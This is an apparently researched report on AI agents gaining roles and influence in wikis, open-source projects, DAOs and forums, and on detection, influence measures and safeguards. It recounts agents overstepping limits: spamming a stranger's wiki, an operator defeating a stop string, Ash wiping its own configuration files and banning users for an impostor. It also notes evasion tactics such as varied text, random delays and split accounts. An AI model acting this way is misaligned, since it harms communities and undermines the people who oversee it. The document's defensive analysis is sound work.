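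Here *p* is the share of candidates who are agents, *t* is the share of agents the test catches, and *f* is the share of humans it wrongly flags. If 200 of the 1,000 candidates were agents, the same test would flag 180 agents and 40 humans, so 82% of the flags would be correct. How likely a flag is to be correct therefore depends on how common agents are, which an institution usually doesn't know.

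The next table applies the error rates from the social media test to the original 1,000 candidates.

| Test | Agents flagged (of 20) | People flagged (of 980) | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Posts only | 14 | 127 | 10% |
| Account history only | 18 | 33 | 35% |
| Posts and history | 18 | 22 | 45% |

Even the best of these tests flags more people than agents. A volunteer community that banned everyone flagged in the first example would lose nearly three people for every agent it removed. Some of those people would appeal, which takes up moderators' time, and others would leave. The community might never learn that it had made a mistake, because a person who leaves without appealing looks much like an agent whose operator has moved on.

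A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and the errors were independent, it would also flag about 16 of the 18 agents but only two or three of the 49 people. But two tests that both rely on long, tidy writing will tend to flag the same people. If a candidate is flagged for writing style, checking their account history would be more useful than running another text detector.

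When a code contribution is flagged as possibly the work of an unknown agent, Ghaleb recommends using the flag to decide what to review, not to determine who wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues advise maintainers to require disclosure if they need to know whether an agent was involved. Disclosure depends on honesty, which is one argument for personhood credentials, digital proofs that an account belongs to one real person.

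### Finding accounts with one controller

On Moltbook, four accounts called EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those Li collected in the first part of the study. Almost all of their comments with usable dates appeared on 5 February 2026. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

On average, these accounts commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared. If they had acted independently, their comments would usually have been minutes apart, so the 12-second gap between them is good evidence of a shared controller or at least a shared program. Their writing would not have revealed the connection, because comments by the same account resembled each other less than a typical Moltbook user's did, and comments by different accounts in the group were no more alike. An operator can vary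 the text by giving the model different instructions. Random delays could hide the timing as well, but they would slow the accounts down.

Similar names can also be a clue that accounts share an operator. Li found that 31% of the 22,020 agents in the early data belonged to groups of at least three accounts with the same basic name, such as MoltBot_1, MoltBot_2 and MoltBot_3. Some of these groups probably had a single operator, but one consisted of 125 accounts with names based on "Gpt", which unrelated people could easily have chosen. According to figures from the security company Wiz that Li cites, about 17,000 human accounts controlled Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents.

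Account names were also a clue on DseWiki, where about half referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, according to Fortune. Anyone could have chosen such a name, so it was weak evidence by itself, as was the use of Microsoft's cloud service. The activity also stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses connected with OpenAI. Together these clues made a much stronger case than any one of them alone.

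Volunteers used the names and repeated phrases from DseWiki to look for more agents. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for matches. He belongs to a group called Swarmchasers, which told Axios it had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Most of the finds were only a few posts, and many had not been independently confirmed. In most cases the volunteers could not tell who ran the agents.

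The available evidence also depends on the institution. The host of a wiki can see visitors' internet addresses, but an open-source maintainer normally can't see them on GitHub. A blockchain doesn't record them either, though it does show payments between accounts and how each account voted.

Unrelated delegates can have similar voting records by chance. If two of them each support 90% of proposals, they will agree about 82% of the time. Closely contested votes are more informative. Two unrelated delegates who are equally likely to take either side have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all of ten votes. But 100 delegates form 4,950 pairs, so about five pairs would have identical records on those ten votes by chance. An investigator who searches all the pairs and reports only the closest match will nearly always find a pair that looks suspicious.

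Agents with different operators may vote alike because they run on the same model, and a careful controller can make its accounts disagree when their votes won't change the outcome. Voting records are stronger evidence of common control when something else links the accounts, such as money from the same wallet.

### How long discovery took

No community discovered any of the well-documented agent cases by routinely running a detector. The table counts from the first known activity.

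| Case | How it came to light | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TomWikiAssist | Wikipedia editors recognised AI writing | Less than a week |
| Kai Gritun | The agent identified itself in an email | One to two weeks |
| DseWiki | The site's moderator noticed the edits | Nine days |
| DseWiki, link to OpenAI | Outside researchers went looking | About three months |
| Fedora | A colleague noticed erratic work | 50 days |

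TomWikiAssist and MJ Rathbun were both easy to recognise as agents. TomWikiAssist disclosed on its user page that it used AI tools, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*. Willison noticed a suspicious row of crustacean emoji, a common joke among OpenClaw users, on MJ Rathbun's profile.

The email from Kai Gritun, an AI agent, arrived in the week before CSO Online published its article on 16 February. The agent's account had been created on 1 February. By then 22 projects had accepted its work, according to longform.social's copy of the article. The maintainers of those projects all had a chance to spot the agent, but the public story of its discovery begins with the agent's own message.

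The 50 days in the Fedora case start from the account's first odd change, but Adam Williamson wrote to its owner only 15 days after it began assigning itself bugs. Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* quotes Williamson calling the results "erratic". If the agent had fixed the bugs properly, he would have had less reason to look through its history.

The moderator of DseWiki had been deleting pages since 2 June, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed the activity until late August. Outside researchers explained who was behind the edits and how they fitted together. A volunteer cleaning up one wiki could see the spam but had little chance of working that out.

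The AI-written accounts on r/changemyview were active for roughly four months. At least one member recognised a bot during that time but did not report it, so a simple way to report suspicions might have exposed the accounts sooner than better detection software would have.

These times probably make detection look faster than it is, because the table leaves out agents that nobody has discovered. The agents in it announced themselves, worked carelessly or produced enormous numbers of edits. A competent agent that kept quiet could stay undiscovered for much longer, and nobody can calculate an average delay without knowing how many such agents exist.

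### Measuring influence from an institution's own records

An institution can use the records it already keeps to measure how much influence an account has, without knowing who controls the account. Three measures would cover much of what matters.

The simplest measure is an account's share of approvals. If a project merges 200 changes in three months and one account approves 60 of them, that account's share is 30%. The project should also count how many of those 60 changes nobody else reviewed. If there were 45, the account alone decided 22.5% of all merged changes. Comments should not count as approvals, even though agents write a great many of them. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) matched about 4.1 million reviews to 12 AI tools. It used signatures in the text as well as known account names, because some agents work through a person's account.

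For votes, the corresponding measure is how often an account is decisive, meaning that the result would have changed if it had voted the other way. This can be very different from its share of the votes. In a DAO with three delegates who have 49, 48 and 3 votes, the smallest delegate decides every proposal on which the other two disagree. If they disagree on 30% of proposals, the smallest delegate is decisive 30% of the time with only 3% of the votes. For Event Horizon's original pool of 7 million votes, the Arbitrum DAO could have counted the proposals where the pool voted with the winning side and the margin was less than 14 million. It should also have counted the proposals that would have missed the quorum without the pool.

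The third measure is how quickly an account gains authority compared with past members who joined under similar rules. If a project has promoted 40 reviewers and only two of them took less than four months, a newcomer who is promoted in three and a half is unusually fast. A fast rise might mean only that somebody works on the project full-time, and a patient agent could rise at the normal speed, so an unusual speed is mainly a reason to look at who supported the promotion and why. This measure would have been useless at xz, where there were no earlier promotions to compare with Jia Tan's.

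These measures avoid much of the base-rate problem because they don't accuse anyone of being an agent. A person who approves a third of a project's changes without a second reader is also a risk, if only because they might fall ill or lose a password. The project can respond the same way whoever controls the account.

Checks on candidates and role-holders still miss influence that an agent has without making a formal decision. If a software project's maintainers merge whatever an agent recommends, the records will show the maintainers' approvals. The project could count how often they follow the agent's advice, but a high rate might only mean that the advice is good. Cases where the agent was wrong are more informative, because they show whether anyone was still checking its recommendations.

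An operator can also divide influence among several accounts so that each looks harmless. If an institution suspects that some accounts are connected, it can add up their influence before it has proof, then judge how much a connection would matter and whether investigating is worth a volunteer's time.

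## Safeguards: who may hold a role, how much it can do, and how it is taken back

Detectors flag too many people and miss quiet agents, so an institution needs rules that work even when it can't tell who runs an account. It can ask more of candidates, give each role less power and make roles easier to end.

### Disclosure rules

Fedora already had a policy on AI when Adam Williamson found an agent closing bugs there in May 2026. The *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (2025) lets people use AI tools but requires them to disclose it when they take a significant part of a contribution from a tool unchanged, normally in a line of the commit message that begins "Assisted-by". The person who submits the work counts as its author and answers for all of it. An earlier draft, Fedora's *Council Policy Proposal*, only encouraged disclosure. The documentation team of Rocky Linux, another Linux distribution,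 has since built on Fedora's rules in its *AI Contribution Policy*.

Fedora's policy also lets reviewers ask an AI tool for analysis and suggestions, but when assessing a contribution takes judgement, the tool must not be the only or final judge. Nobody may use AI to evaluate a person's standing in the community, for example when choosing leaders. A human has to answer for every accepted contribution, even if an automated system carries out the decision. An agent that approved changes on its own judgement would therefore break the rules, although the policy has no clause on agents as candidates for a role.

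None of these safeguards helped in May 2026, whoever was running the agent. It's FOSS, which blames a stolen account, concludes that the policy could not have applied. Disclosure rules mainly affect people who are willing to follow them, but they also let a community remove an undisclosed agent once it finds one, without first proving that the agent's work was bad.

The incident revived an argument about two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, besides a password. After the xz backdoor, Fedora had only recommended it for packagers with unusually wide rights. Bugzilla, where the agent did much of its work, has separate accounts and may not support it. Michael Catanzaro, a GNOME developer, said he used it everywhere except Fedora, where it didn't work properly with another login tool. A second factor makes an account harder to steal,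 but it doesn't stop the owner from letting an agent use the account.

### Bot approval on Wikipedia

Wikipedia requires a bot's operator to apply for approval before the bot starts editing. The operator describes a task, and a group of experienced volunteers discusses it and usually orders a trial. Any approval covers only that task. A bot that uses administrator powers needs an operator who is already an administrator, so the position stays with a person the community has chosen.

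This system works when operators apply or when a bot edits fast enough for people to notice. The Wikipedian reports that during the TomWikiAssist affair, some editors argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that an agent can edit at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist did.

Wikipedia editors accepted a stricter guideline on 20 March 2026, after reports about AI text had overwhelmed them for months, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous guideline had only banned AI from writing new articles from scratch. The new wording, which Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces, prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to suggest basic corrections to their own writing and to translate articles from other languages. Ilyas Lebleu,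 who proposed the guideline, was worried about agents as well as people. Lebleu told Reporters' Lab that an agent could "run wild 24 hours per day" (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

The guideline covers article text, so an agent could avoid most of it by reverting vandalism, sorting pages into categories and commenting in discussions. That sort of work helped Eostrix win more than 120 votes. The agent would still need approval as a bot, but a dishonest operator would not ask for it.

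Editors also tried to stop TomWikiAssist by posting a string of text meant to shut down Claude-based agents, but this kind of stop signal depends on the operator's cooperation. The string seemed to silence the agent the first time but failed the second time. An editor then looked through the project's public code and found that the operator had changed it between the two attempts.

### Sponsors and limits on newcomers

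When a project requires sponsors, as Kubernetes does, an existing member must risk some of their reputation on each newcomer. An agent can send 100 pull requests in two weeks much more easily than it can find 100 sponsors. But a sponsor often knows no more about a newcomer than the online record everyone else can see. Lasse Collin worked with Jia Tan for more than two years and would presumably have vouched for the account.

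Agents that get in could also sponsor others. If every member may sponsor two newcomers a year, one hidden agent could become three after a year, nine after two and 27 after three. A project can slow this by letting only long-standing members sponsor newcomers, and by rechecking the other members a sponsor brought in when one of them turns out badly.

GitHub added several controls on outsiders in 2026. In February, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced that projects could turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who can already write to the code. In June, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) introduced a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. Twelve days later, *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) introduced an option to let only collaborators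 open issues. In August, *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced that an organisation could apply one cap to all its projects.

An agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. The mapping program GRASS started with a limit of 20, high enough not to bother regular contributors. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, exempted nobody, hoping that the limit would still help if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account. That works only if the account lacks write access, because GitHub exempts anyone who has it.

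The cap would barely have affected Kai Gritun, which rarely sent the same project more than one pull request. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is exploring limits that work across projects. It also plans to automatically exempt contributors who have an earlier merged pull request, an old enough account or membership of an organisation. An agent can qualify by farming reputation to get a pull request merged, or by waiting until its account is old enough.

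OpenClaw's maintainers have seen people exploit a similar signal. The project displayed badges for merged pull requests, and some people copied other contributors' work to collect them, Vincent Koc explains in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. The maintainers now pay more attention to tests, screenshots and transcripts of a contributor's conversation with an agent. These help a reviewer judge whether someone thought about the change, but an agent could produce all of them.

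Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that limits on entry reduce the number of poor submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. In both the xz attack and the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through software packages, the malicious releases came from accounts that projects already trusted. Chiang thinks projects still need code reviewers and better management of permissions.

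### Proving that there is a person

In March 2026 Reddit announced an "[App]" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. It also began asking some suspicious accounts to prove that a human was behind them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that for now they do this with Face ID or a passkey, a login stored on the user's device. Reddit may restrict an account that fails. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company wanted to confirm that a person existed, "not who that person is" (quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, 2026).

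A check like this shows that somebody unlocked a device. An agent's operator can do that in a few seconds and then hand the account back to the agent. One operator could do this for many accounts, as the Zurich researchers could have done for theirs.

Reddit also claims to cancel nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day and to look for bots from the moment an account opens, according to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026). Since votes produce karma, this should make reputation farming harder. The figure doesn't include fake votes that Reddit misses.

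Personhood credentials are meant to stop one person from opening many accounts, without revealing who that person is. An issuer, such as a government or a company, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It might examine an official document, meet the applicant or scan part of their body. World ID, which Reddit is considering, uses an orb-shaped scanner.

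In a common design, the applicant's device keeps a secret number, *s*, that the issuer has approved. When the person joins a forum, the device calculates a pseudonym from the secret and the forum's name:

pseudonym = H(*s*, forum)

H is a one-way function, so nobody can recover the secret from the pseudonym. The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the forum that the pseudonym came from an approved secret without revealing that secret. If the person tries to join again, the device produces the same pseudonym, so the forum can refuse the second account. The device produces a different pseudonym for another forum, so the two forums can't match the person's accounts. The issuer knows who has a credential but not where they use it.

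The limit of one account per person applies to each issuer separately, so a forum that accepts credentials from five issuers might admit the same person five times. People can also rent out their credentials. Even so, by the earlier formula for quadratic voting, a credential that makes accounts 25 times more expensive cuts an attacker's votes to a fifth.

A valid credential does not show who makes an account's decisions. Event Horizon's users could all have held valid credentials and still voted through agents. Credentials are therefore more useful against Sybil attacks than for keeping agents out of a role.

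### A cap on agents' votes

A DAO that accepts agents as voters could limit their combined power. Xia and colleagues express this "bounded influence" condition as a formula:

Σ w(*a*, *s*) ≤ τ × Σ w(*p*, *s*)

The left sum covers every AI agent *a*, and the right sum covers every participant *p*, including the agents. The function w gives a participant's voting weight when the blockchain is in state *s*, and τ is a fraction chosen by the DAO. If τ is 10% and there are 100 million votes, agents may together hold up to 10 million.

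The limit is weaker than it looks when few people vote. If people cast 5 million votes and the agents cast all 10 million of theirs, the agents have two-thirds of the votes cast. In general, if people cast a fraction *q* of all available votes, and agents hold a fraction *x* and always vote, the agents' share of the votes cast is:

*x* / (*x* + *q*)

To keep agents to 10% of the votes cast when *q* is 5%, the DAO would have to limit them to about 0.56% of all available votes. It could instead apply the cap to each ballot and scale down the agents' votes after voting closes. Agents would then have more influence when turnout is high and less when it is low, which is when an attacker would most want to use them.

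Xia and colleagues know of no DAO that enforces such a cap, and doubt that blockchain rules alone could. No existing identity system for agents can withstand a Sybil attack. A cap on declared agents also gives operators a reason to pass their agents off as people. A person can also vote exactly as an agent advises, and the DAO would count that as a human vote.

### Second approvals, delays and vetoes

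A project can require two people to agree before a change goes in or a ban takes effect. At xz, Jia Tan could merge changes and publish releases without anybody else's approval. A second maintainer might have questioned the odd test files.

The lending service Moonwell lost $1.78 million in February 2026 despite several layers of review, after a configuration error priced a token at $1.12 when it was worth about $2,200. A human developer had written a related pull request with some help from Claude. It passed a review by GitHub's Copilot, a human review and reportedly an outside audit, according to Xia and colleagues. Moonwell blamed the configuration and did not single out AI-written code. Each reviewer may have read less carefully because others were checking.

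AI reviewers make approvals harder to count. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a new Copilot tier that uses eight agents to look for bugs and combines their findings into a single review. Eight agents may well find more bugs than one would, but a second approval is meant to stop one party from deciding alone, and eight agents from one company don't provide eight independent decisions. A project should count only approvals from people and treat the agents' findings as advice.

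Delays give opponents time to react. Requiring voters to hold tokens for some time before a vote also stops people from voting with tokens borrowed through a flash loan, which lasts for only one transaction. But delays help only if somebody is watching and can intervene, which is why they did not protect Term Finance or BarnBridge.

A veto group can block decisions but not make them. Arbitrum's committee, for instance, could block the pool's votes but not use them. Seats on such a group are also positions of authority. A hidden agent with a veto could block its own removal, so members should not be able to veto decisions about themselves.

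### Narrow permissions and useful logs

In November 2026 GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available. These workflows run coding agents inside a project's automated tasks. By default the agent can only read, and a separate job with its own limited permissions makes any changes, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). This protection does not cover workflows where maintainers give the agent direct write permission or add custom jobs. Overworked maintainers may be tempted to do so after approving many harmless changes.

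On a blockchain, a DAO can give an agent a key that expires, a spending limit or the right to make only certain payments. Xia and colleagues add that these limits must hold even when an agent combines several permitted actions. An agent limited to $100 per payment can still spend $10,000 in 100 payments unless its total spending is also limited.

People can use logs to reconstruct what a role-holder did, as Williamson did from the Fedora account's history. The agent's own explanations are less useful than a record of what it read, which model it used, what instructions it had and which actions it took. The institution should keep this record where the agent can't change it. Ash wiped its own configuration files for an impostor, and MJ Rathbun's operator could not say when a line in the agent's personality file had appeared.

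| Limit | Route to authority it blocks | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on agents' votes | An openly appointed delegate gathering too many votes | Hidden agents, and people who follow an agent's advice |
| Second approval | One trusted or stolen account acting alone | Two accounts with one controller |
| Delay | A surprise vote with bought or borrowed tokens | A slow rise through useful work |
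| Veto group | A majority built from bought or delegated votes | Winning seats on the veto group |
| Narrow permissions | A small role that brings wide powers with it | Gradual requests for more permissions |
| Logs | A quiet build-up of decisions by one account | Influence through advice, if nobody records it |

### Taking a role back

If a role expires, the institution does not have to act to remove whoever holds it, as it would with a permanent role. This matters in communities where most members are busy or absent. Stack Exchange moderators normally serve for life, whereas Arbitrum's loan of votes would have ended after a year even if nobody had objected. Expiry is less useful when renewal becomes automatic, which is likely if the agent has caused no obvious trouble and nobody wants to take back its work.

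Recall lets members remove someone from a role before a term ends. On the English Wikipedia, an administrator must face a new vote if 25 extended confirmed editors sign a petition within 30 days. An operator could abuse this against an administrator who investigates agents. Getting 25 accounts to the required 500 edits each would take 12,500 edits, fewer than agents made on DseWiki in early summer 2026. But the petition would only start a vote, and 25 little-known accounts signing together would attract attention.

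After removing an agent, the institution still has to deal with the agent's past decisions. Suppose an agent on a forum hides 100 posts a day and nobody notices a problem for 50 days, which is how long the odd activity lasted at Fedora. Checking those 5,000 decisions at a minute each would take about 83 hours. If the forum had limited the agent to 20 posts a day, the check would take about 17 hours. Restoring the posts will not bring back members who left because the agent hid their posts.

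A role is hardest to take back when the institution depends on its holder, as Arbitrum's DAO depended on the pool's votes to reach quorum. A DAO can avoid this dependence by not counting votes lent from its own treasury toward quorum. Those votes can still affect the result, but the DAO doesn't need them to act.

Dependence on an agent's labour builds up more slowly. Imagine a forum with five moderators who each have four hours a week, and reports that take 15 hours a week to handle. They bring in an agent, the forum grows, and after two years the reports would take people 40 hours a week. The moderators still have the right to dismiss the agent, but together they have only 20 hours. If two of them have left because there seemed to be little to do, the remaining three have 12. They could prepare for losing the agent by training replacements, arranging a second tool from another supplier,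 or deciding which parts of the forum they would close.

### Rules from developers and the law

Developers also try to limit what their models will seek. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to gain or keep power in unauthorised ways, to refuse power it should not have, and to cooperate with people who oversee or revoke the power it does have. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to pursue self-preservation, escape from shutdown or the accumulation of resources as ends in themselves, and to stay within an agreed scope when they work autonomously.

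These rules address a model seeking power on its own more directly than a model seeking power on an operator's orders. If an operator tells an agent to become a moderator of a knitting forum, the operator has authorised the attempt but the forum hasn't, and a developer's rules mostly concern the people the model works for. Rules on honesty may help the forum more. Anthropic tells Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and TomWikiAssist, which ran on Claude, disclosed what it was after editors raised the matter. That is only one case, and an operator who wants to hide an agent can choose another model or retrain an open one.

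Written rules also don't guarantee that agents will follow them. Agents that OpenAI treated as its own used DseWiki, a stranger's wiki, as a message board for weeks. The wiki's moderator had not agreed to this, though the agents may not have wanted influence as an end in itself.

House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in Ohio in September 2025, proposed to deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from serving as company officers, directors or managers. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the end of the two-year legislative session on 31 December 2026. Many company laws already require directors to be natural persons, so a ban on AI directors would often confirm existing law.

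The law scholar Zhaoyi Li proposed the opposite in *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024). Heminway explains in *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026) that Li would let AI agents serve as independent directors, in a minority on the board. Li argues that they could reduce familiar problems with human boards, such as directors who put their own interests first or are less independent than they appear, and wide variation in directors' quality. Under Li's proposal, the law would require a certain number of human directors, set term limits and renewal rules for AI directors, and let shareholders sue over their conduct.

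Li's plan includes safeguards that a cautious DAO might also use, such as a cap on seats and roles that expire. Li and the supporters of a ban disagree mainly over responsibility. In *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ says that "a bot cannot be held personally responsible in law". Li would change the law to allow legal action against an AI director. But an agent has no freedom to lose, and unless the law gives it assets, a company or insurer would have to pay. Heminway also lists the danger that human directors might give an AI's opinion too much weight, in which case it would have more influence than a minority seat suggests.

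Heminway is not persuaded that AI directors are ready, but thinks the proposal has become more important because Delaware has announced plans for a type of company directed by AI. In 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI called SKAI a seat and a vote on its board, and the fund's chief executive said SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. Birchall reports that SKAI remains on the board as a pilot, even though the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law.

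These laws barely apply to the institutions where agents have been most active. A forum moderator or open-source committer is not normally a company director. A foundation that employs a project's developers, or a company that holds a DAO's assets, may have directors, but different people may merge the code and cast the votes.

### What the safeguards cost

Identity checks most burden people with good reasons to hide their identity, such as a Wikipedia editor in a country that punishes criticism. Credentials can hide a person's name from the forum, but the person still has to trust the issuer. Rules requiring operators to identify themselves have a similar problem. TomWikiAssist published the name of its alleged operator, although Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing editors' identities, and other editors could not be sure that the name was correct.

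Limits on entry can keep out the people a project will need later. If only collaborators may open pull requests, a newcomer can't send the first small fix that might eventually lead to commit access. Maintainers have fewer pull requests to review this year, but the project may have nobody to replace them in five years. OpenClaw's maintainers chose to keep contributions open, and Koc says a good proportion of the first-time pull requests they merged came from people who were not developers. Some had used an agent to fix a problem of their own and finished the change with a maintainer's help.

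Every sponsor, second approval and veto also uses volunteers' time, which agents have already made scarcer. GitHub's users merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million. Better tools may save volunteers some of that time. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Reddit gave more moderators access to an AI-powered Rules Hub in August 2026. A community that relies on such tools should plan for when the supplier withdraws them.

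### A set of measures for five moderators

A hobby forum with five volunteer moderators might want an agent to help sort reports. Most members use pseudonyms, and each moderator has a few hours a week. The moderators could protect the forum without checking every member's identity.

| Measure | Evidence for it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents carry a label, and the moderators know who runs each one | TomWikiAssist disclosed itself; the Fedora agent didn't | Weak against hidden agents |
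| A new moderator needs two sponsors and a personhood credential | Jia Tan and Eostrix had good records | Strong that records can mislead, weak that these checks would be enough |
| The agent may hide 20 posts a day but can't ban, delete or appoint | Ash banned people from a list that a stranger controlled | Strong that the danger is real |
| Two human moderators approve permanent bans and deletions | A worn-down reviewer merged a bad patch at Fedora; several reviews missed Moonwell's error | Mixed |
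| Permanent deletions and new appointments wait three days | BonkDAO had no delay; Term Finance's delay failed | Mixed |
| The agent's role ends after three months unless three moderators renew it | Arbitrum took back votes when a delegate changed how it used them | One case |
| The moderators work without the agent for one week every three months | Arbitrum's worries about quorum | Indirect; no forum is known to have tried it |
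| The forum never passes to a new owner just because an account is active | Attackers adopted abandoned Arch packages | Strong |

The moderators should make it easier to stop the agent than to start it. Any one of them could switch it off, but three would have to agree to switch it back on. A moderator who switches it off too quickly then gives the others some extra work for a few days, and someone who steals a single account can't restore the agent. The agent's own recommendation never counts as one of the two approvals for a ban.

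Three days is long enough for somebody to notice most mistakes, if people read the log. Suppose five moderators each have a 20% chance of reading it on any given day, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reads it is 67% after one day and about 96% after three. In practice, each may assume that another has read it, so they would do better to take turns.

The second approvals need not take much time. If the forum has six permanent bans or deletions a week and each second look takes five minutes, the total is half an hour a week. Moderators who have time for only one measure should restrict the agent's permissions, because that protects the forum whether the agent makes a mistake, follows a bad instruction or obeys a stranger.
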